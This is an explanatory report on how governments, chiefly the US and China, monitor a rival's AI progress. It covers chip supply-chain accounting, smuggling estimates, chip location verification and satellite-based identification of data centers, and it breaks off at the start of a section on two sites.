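# Observing a rival's AI progress through intelligence and technical monitoring

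## What states want to know about a rival's AI, and what there is to observe

Monitoring a rival's AI progress is intelligence work that tries to establish how advanced another state's AI is and how quickly it is improving, usually without that state's consent. Governments have done comparable work on foreign missiles and nuclear weapons programs since the 1940s. For AI, most of the attention falls on the United States and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by the research institute Epoch AI, places both far ahead of every other country. American intelligence agencies publish some of their conclusions about China. In their March 2026 threat assessment, they called it the most capable competitor in AI and judged that it aims to take the lead from the United States by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

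### The parts of an AI project

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build systems at least as capable as the best in existence. It needs specialized chips, buildings to hold them, and electricity to run and cool them. It also needs researchers, the methods they devise, and a great deal of data. The product is a trained model, stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

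The part of an AI project that outsiders can see best is its compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialized chips, used to develop and run AI. Because chips differ, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them. By its figures, the largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and a power capacity of 946 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, close to the needs of a mid-sized city.

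Methods, data and weights leave almost no physical trace. People can pass on a method in conversation, and a set of weights fits on ordinary storage drives. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examined how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research and concluded that chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Even these help detect only large-scale work. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

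Researchers are moderately easy to observe. They publish papers, change jobs, attend conferences and talk to friends, and there are not very many of them. Scher's rough estimates of the number of people relevant to frontier development range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. An intelligence service can track much of a population that size, as long as people rather than AI systems do most of the research.

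Chips can be used for training, inference or research experiments, so counting them does not establish what a rival is doing with them. Training produces a model. The chips process huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the model's weights little by little until it performs well. Inference is running a finished model for users, which takes compute every time someone asks it a question. Research experiments support training. Developers build small test models, generate artificial data and try out ideas, many of which fail.

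AI developers appear to spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the training runs behind their released models. Those runs accounted for about 10% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese company. The sample is small, the error bars are wide, and the figures measure money rather than calculations performed. Still, they suggest that a frontier project consists mostly of many smaller jobs rather than one huge training run that a watcher could catch in progress.

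### How intelligence services collect information

US intelligence agencies divide their work by type of source. The definitions below follow *What is Intelligence?*, a guide from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies.

- Imagery intelligence consists of pictures, from cameras, radar or other sensors, often on satellites. Analysts combine it with maps and other location data to produce geospatial intelligence.
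- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic transmissions. In the United States it is the job of the National Security Agency (NSA).
- Measurement and signature intelligence identifies a target by its physical traits. For a data center, the heat that its cooling system gives off would be one.
- Human intelligence is information from people. The public associates it with secret agents, but by ODNI's account overt collectors, such as military attachés and officers who debrief travelers, do most of it.
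- Open-source intelligence draws on anything public, including newspapers, journals, commercial databases and the internet.

Arms control treaties call a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, national technical means. Using them requires no consent from the state observed. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows that language for a proposed AI treaty. No such treaty is in force, so a state that wants to hide an AI project is free to obstruct its rivals' monitoring. A project whose existence, size or purpose a state hides in this way is called a covert project. Even if it were hidden from satellites, ordinary people could still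 expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists social media posts and news reports among the sources that could reveal the construction of a secret data center.

### Why the view matters

Curiosity about a competitor would justify some of this effort, but a theory of deterrence calls for much more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) were possible, no great power would stand by while a rival acquired it alone. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

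The development they fear most is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. They illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and sets them all to work on a successor. Even if the whole arrangement sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. (The copies would be models running on chips, so from outside their work would look much like inference for ordinary customers.)

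Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from quiet tampering with a training run to missile strikes on data centers. They describe a resulting standoff in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, depends on states being able to see those projects. Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage first among their tactics, since saboteurs have to know what to hit, and a government that doubts its rivals can find its project has little reason to fear them. They think observation is fairly easy, because satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers and one unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat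 program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spying alone. Critics dispute whether MAIM could work if observation turned out to be poor.

### Four separate questions

To judge how far along a rival is, a state has to ask at least four questions: how much capacity the rival has, what it uses that capacity for, how capable the resulting AI is, and how fast that AI is improving. A good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

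Capacity is the easiest to estimate, because it depends on chips, buildings and power, but it is still hard to judge from outside. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has a power capacity of 1,037 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, yet Epoch AI estimates that it holds about a quarter less compute, 818,000 H100-equivalents. The two sites use different chips, so a watcher who knew only their power capacity would rank them by compute in the wrong order. Company totals are even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips between that laboratory and its other businesses, even though Google is a listed company in an open country and was not trying to conceal a weapon.

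It is harder to tell what the capacity is used for, because developers may run experiments, train models and serve users at the same site. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. A country's total compute also doesn't show how much its leading developers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the company named on a data center may not be the one using it. An intelligence service generally needs an inside source, intercepted messages or internal records to learn what a particular set of chips is doing.

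Anyone can test a model's capability if the company has released it. If not, the evidence has to come from people who have used the model or from documents about it. Compute is a guide to capability, and Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation above 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. But developers differ in algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with its efficiency in January 2025.

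Estimating a rival's rate of improvement requires repeated observations, and the result depends heavily on which quantity the observer tracks. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a rise of nine or ten times. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose more over the same period, about 17 times, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Neither figure includes gains from better methods. An intelligence recursion could also raise the rate of improvement abruptly without any new construction.

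### Two ways to be wrong

An intelligence service can miss a dangerous project (a false negative) or see one that does not exist (a false positive). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a scenario for each. In the false positive, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sets plans in motion to sabotage a commercial project, and China retaliates. In the false negative, American spies fail to learn that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone has tried to stop it.

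In the stockpile example, the analysts have counted the chips correctly but are wrong about what the chips are for, and a more accurate count would only have made them more confident in that mistake. In the example of the new design, the count could also be perfect and still not help. Better satellites would therefore do little to prevent either error. A government can make one error less likely by changing how much evidence it demands before it acts, but this makes the other more likely. To reduce both at once, it needs better information about how the rival uses its chips and how capable its AI is.

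### The observers, and how much the two countries show

In the United States, the intelligence agencies and a few technical offices do this work. Gabbard (2026), as Director of National Intelligence, presented that year's threat assessment to the Senate alongside the heads of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI and the NSA. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called on the agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. Their partners include the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

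China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security. AI Frontiers considers it safe to assume that China monitors American government laboratories and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, but there is firmer evidence that Chinese companies pay close attention to American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against leading American models. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them.

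The United States and China are each more open than the other in some ways. American developers mostly keep their best models' weights private, but much about the companies is public. Permits and financial filings describe their data centers, and Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, listed in its *Leading AI companies*. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax and says Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, because China places fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence and its leading firms have close ties to the state.

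China's pattern is nearly the reverse. Its data centers are hard for outsiders to document. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the organization's public database covered about 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites, of which only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, attributes the low number to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of what China has built. But most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. American analysts can therefore download these models without access to the laboratories. Chinese companies also disclose some facts for business reasons. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both had to disclose their spending when they listed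 their shares in Hong Kong.

The United States and China may have different goals in AI. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan describes a Chinese industry more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than in the enormous data centers on which American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. American analysts who look for a Chinese copy of an American project could overlook a serious effort that is smaller and cheaper.

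The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China's release of open weights is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. Beijing could end the releases if they stopped serving its interests, and foreign analysts would then lose their best view of what Chinese laboratories can do.

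## Counting a rival's AI chips through the supply chain

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist without entering the rival's territory. Analysts estimate how many chips these companies have sold, assign as many as they can to known owners, and treat the rest as chips that a secret project could be using.

### Why outsiders can count production

An AI chip has two main components. A logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies, feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out how few companies each step depends on:

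- **Lithography machines.** Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- **Advanced logic.** TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of it.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. CXMT, a Chinese company, has only recently begun to produce it in quantity.
- **Advanced packaging.** TSMC dominates here too, and no other company matches its scale.

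Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Because there are so few suppliers, analysts can also check their chip counts against the parts each designer used. Epoch AI estimates how much of TSMC's logic and packaging output, and how much high-bandwidth memory, each leading chip designer used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A designer cannot have produced many more chips than its share of those parts allows.

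A supplier can know exactly how much it made and still be wrong about who bought it. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### From sales to a remainder

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, estimates them mainly from revenue, prices, press reports and analysts' estimates. It converts sales to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia discloses the most, and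 least confident in its Amazon figures.

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes how the organization does this using financial filings, capital spending, analysts' research and its own work on data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the results, the world had 20.2 million units at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

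The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips can be quite different, because one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, while an H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, counts as about 0.15.

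Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents are probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners in this group are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of data centers. Others are businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. But nobody has published a full breakdown, so the accounts alone cannot rule out a secret cluster of up to 3.36 million, three times the size of Colossus 2. The chips could also be split among 336 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, roughly the size below which satellites may start to miss them.

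A project inside China that used only officially purchased chips could use at most the 1.12 million attributed to Chinese owners, about what Colossus 2 holds. The practical limit is lower, because reaching that number would require the government to take all of them from the companies now using them.

These figures are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that newly sold computing capacity is growing about 2.5 times a year, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world stock a year earlier. If analysts still cannot name the owners of 22% of the total, as at the end of 2025, the untraced share will be more than 9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. That would double the room for a hidden project even if analysts were as good at tracing chips as before.

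Customs records offer another way to count chips, by showing where they went regardless of who owns them. Using these records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Its estimate by ownership put China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two estimates measure different things and cover different periods.

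### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been moving them there anyway. Smuggled chips enter the accounts as ordinary sales to buyers elsewhere, so most of them are probably among the 3.36 million with no named owner. Diversion is easy, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these sales can send it to China.

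The most thorough public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, and the top of the interval would be more than half.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled. For the diversion estimate, it added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

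Epoch AI based the resale estimate on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then raised the result to allow for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

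The diversion estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80% implies a true total of 125,000, while a rate of 10% implies a million. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same study gives the top of the range as 60%. It drew on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. It expected a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct the earlier shipments. These analogies are sensible, but no one has measured the rate for chips.

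Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China, but also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the servers that reached China were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

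The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalog of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. This evidence is weaker than an indictment, and Epoch AI acknowledged that possibly none of the missing chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque and that its owners may have ties to China.

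Before Epoch AI made its estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, then estimated 2025 and added the two years together. Epoch AI converted the figures in the table to H100-equivalents for comparison, and 90% intervals are in parentheses.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
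| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Each group's median for the two years lies well inside the other's interval. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to its assumption that smugglers moved more of the newest and most powerful chips. But the three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers from CNAS.

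The CNAS figures are rough. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median of 312,000 for 2025, up from 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment became public.

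Official records also contain some evidence of chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Searches for individual transactions have found far less. C4ADS searched about six months of Chinese government procurement documents and found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million.

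Prosecutors, export officials, reporters and several research groups have been looking for smuggled chips, but the top of the best public estimate is still more than five times the bottom. Even that range may be too narrow, because Epoch AI produced it by averaging the diversion and resale estimates, and it notes that averaging narrows an interval. In each of those two estimates, the top is nine or ten times the bottom. An intelligence service with intercepted messages might do better, but there is no public evidence that one has.

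Smuggling also increases the maximum computing power that a hidden project inside China could have. Chinese companies officially acquired 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million, and adding the top of its interval brings it to about 2.7 million.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk tried to count all of China's compute, whether owned or rented. It arrived at a median of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

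| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague made a separate estimate based on how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. ChinaTalk found this encouraging but was confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude.

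Domestic production is easier to estimate than smuggling, because many of the companies publish reports or are preparing to sell shares. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. The rest came from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, which Epoch AI's database of chip sales does not cover. Their chips add about 200,000 H100-equivalents to the most a hidden project could have. Converting Chinese chips to H100-equivalents is also uncertain, because few outsiders have been able to test whether the chips perform as advertised.

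Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia is expected to ship that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals, Huawei's total would be no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

The forecast for 2026 comes from counting memory. Huawei cannot finish a chip without it, and high-bandwidth memory is what China lacks most. Epoch AI looked at each supply of memory and worked out how many chips it could support:

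- Lower-speed memory, probably from CXMT, is enough for 750,000 chips of a model that Huawei appears to have designed around the shortage.
- Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the end of 2024, together with memory smuggled in 2025, is enough for 430,000.
- High-bandwidth memory from Chinese makers is enough for 240,000.
- Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory is enough for 80,000.

The total of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans. But about a third of the chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, so uncertainty about smuggling also makes the estimate of domestic production uncertain. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei had ten times as much usable smuggled memory as domestic memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as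 Nvidia.

A hidden Chinese project could therefore use domestic chips, but for the next few years there would not be enough of them to rival the total compute of the United States. The project would not necessarily need that much, since all of Huawei's 2026 output would provide about four-fifths of the compute of Colossus 2.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export rules generally permit. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, which is the largest source in its count and the one it is least confident about. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also guessed at a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. It asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese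 companies, but none would say.

Counting chips by owner misses those a rival rents from other companies. Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so a chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance counts as Oracle's. Chinese developers may therefore be renting some of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a named owner, and better tracing of ownership would not reveal it.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay would matter for a run spread across several countries, but much less for one inside a single large cluster, where the chips mainly exchange data with each other. A better reason to worry less about rented chips is that the cloud provider can see who is paying and cut the customer off, so rented chips are a poor choice for a project that a government wants to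 keep secret. ChinaTalk wants Washington to require cloud companies to identify their customers, a rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

### Checking where chips are

Verifying chips' locations remotely would replace some of this guesswork with measurement. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the signal makes the round trip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the owner of a chip in Singapore can show that it is not in Beijing. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated the technique on Nvidia H100s.

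Researchers at CSET compared timed signals with satellite positioning, inspections in person, by mail and by video, and several other methods. Tavenner reports that they judged only timed signals and physical inspections to be accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough to use. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up, because timed signals have serious limitations.

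As of mid-November 2026, American law did not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require it for advanced chips sent abroad, and Congress was considering the act for the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including timed signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman argued that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, since the owner could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrived.

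The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia had already announced in December 2025 that it had technology that could meet some of the requirements (*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

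For now, enforcement depends on older methods. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), but the House still had to pass it.

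If the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will help mostly with chips exported after its rules take effect. It won't count the hundreds of thousands already smuggled into China or the chips Huawei makes. A timed signal also cannot identify who is renting a chip, so a Chinese developer could rent an American chip in Malaysia that passes every location check.

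## Finding large data centers by satellite, heat and electricity use

Supply-chain accounts can show how many chips a rival might have but rarely where they are, so analysts look for the buildings that house them. A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. This makes cooling the main feature for identifying large sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

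### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI begins its search for a data center with a lead, usually from a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

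At a candidate site, they look for three kinds of equipment that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** These usually run on diesel and stand in a row beside the building.
- **A substation.** This connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray yard of boxes and cables. In China a building often covers it, but the cables still come out.

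The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The formula is:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

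To convert power to compute, Epoch AI divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For many chips, it assumes this total is 1.74 times what the chip itself draws. A 1,000-watt chip would then need 1,740 watts in all, and a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 of them. Analysts usually can't see which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

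Satellite images can also show when a building starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began. Epoch AI judged the first building operational in June 2025, because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans showed the colored smears that moving objects leave in satellite images. In March 2026, water vapor above its cooling towers suggested that it was still running. A second building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI did not count that building as operational until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August the campus had an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

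### How far off the estimates can be

Cooling equipment can run at different settings, so its true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This test slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would probably have between 71 and 140.

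The errors grow if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centers are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

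The type of chip would probably be the largest source of error in estimating a secret site's computing power. Epoch AI has raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger, which uses Huawei chips. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. This mistake is realistic because, with smuggling, a Chinese site could contain either kind of chip.

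Epoch AI checks its estimates against other evidence where it can. For the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six sources with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. But some of the best evidence about American sites comes from permits and company statements, and a rival government can withhold such documents about its own sites.

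### How much of the world Epoch AI covers

Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46% of the total, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and its database lacks many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

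It covers much less of China, where it had only three sites in September. Cottier and Bye (2026) reported in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in the country, yet had only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in November. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger one, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents that possibly belong to ByteDance. The two sites together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million, even excluding the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

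Other researchers have found many more Chinese data centers than Epoch AI has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had mapped more than 1,000, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. This total includes data centers of all kinds, so it does not show how many contain AI chips. It does suggest that Epoch AI's list is short more because its work is unfinished than because China conceals its buildings well. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity still differ by a factor of 15.

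### Two sites seen from above

Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can reveal. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images are of limited use for tracking compute because they do not readily show the number of chips, their type or their power use. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst tested what ordinary commercial images could show at two sites.

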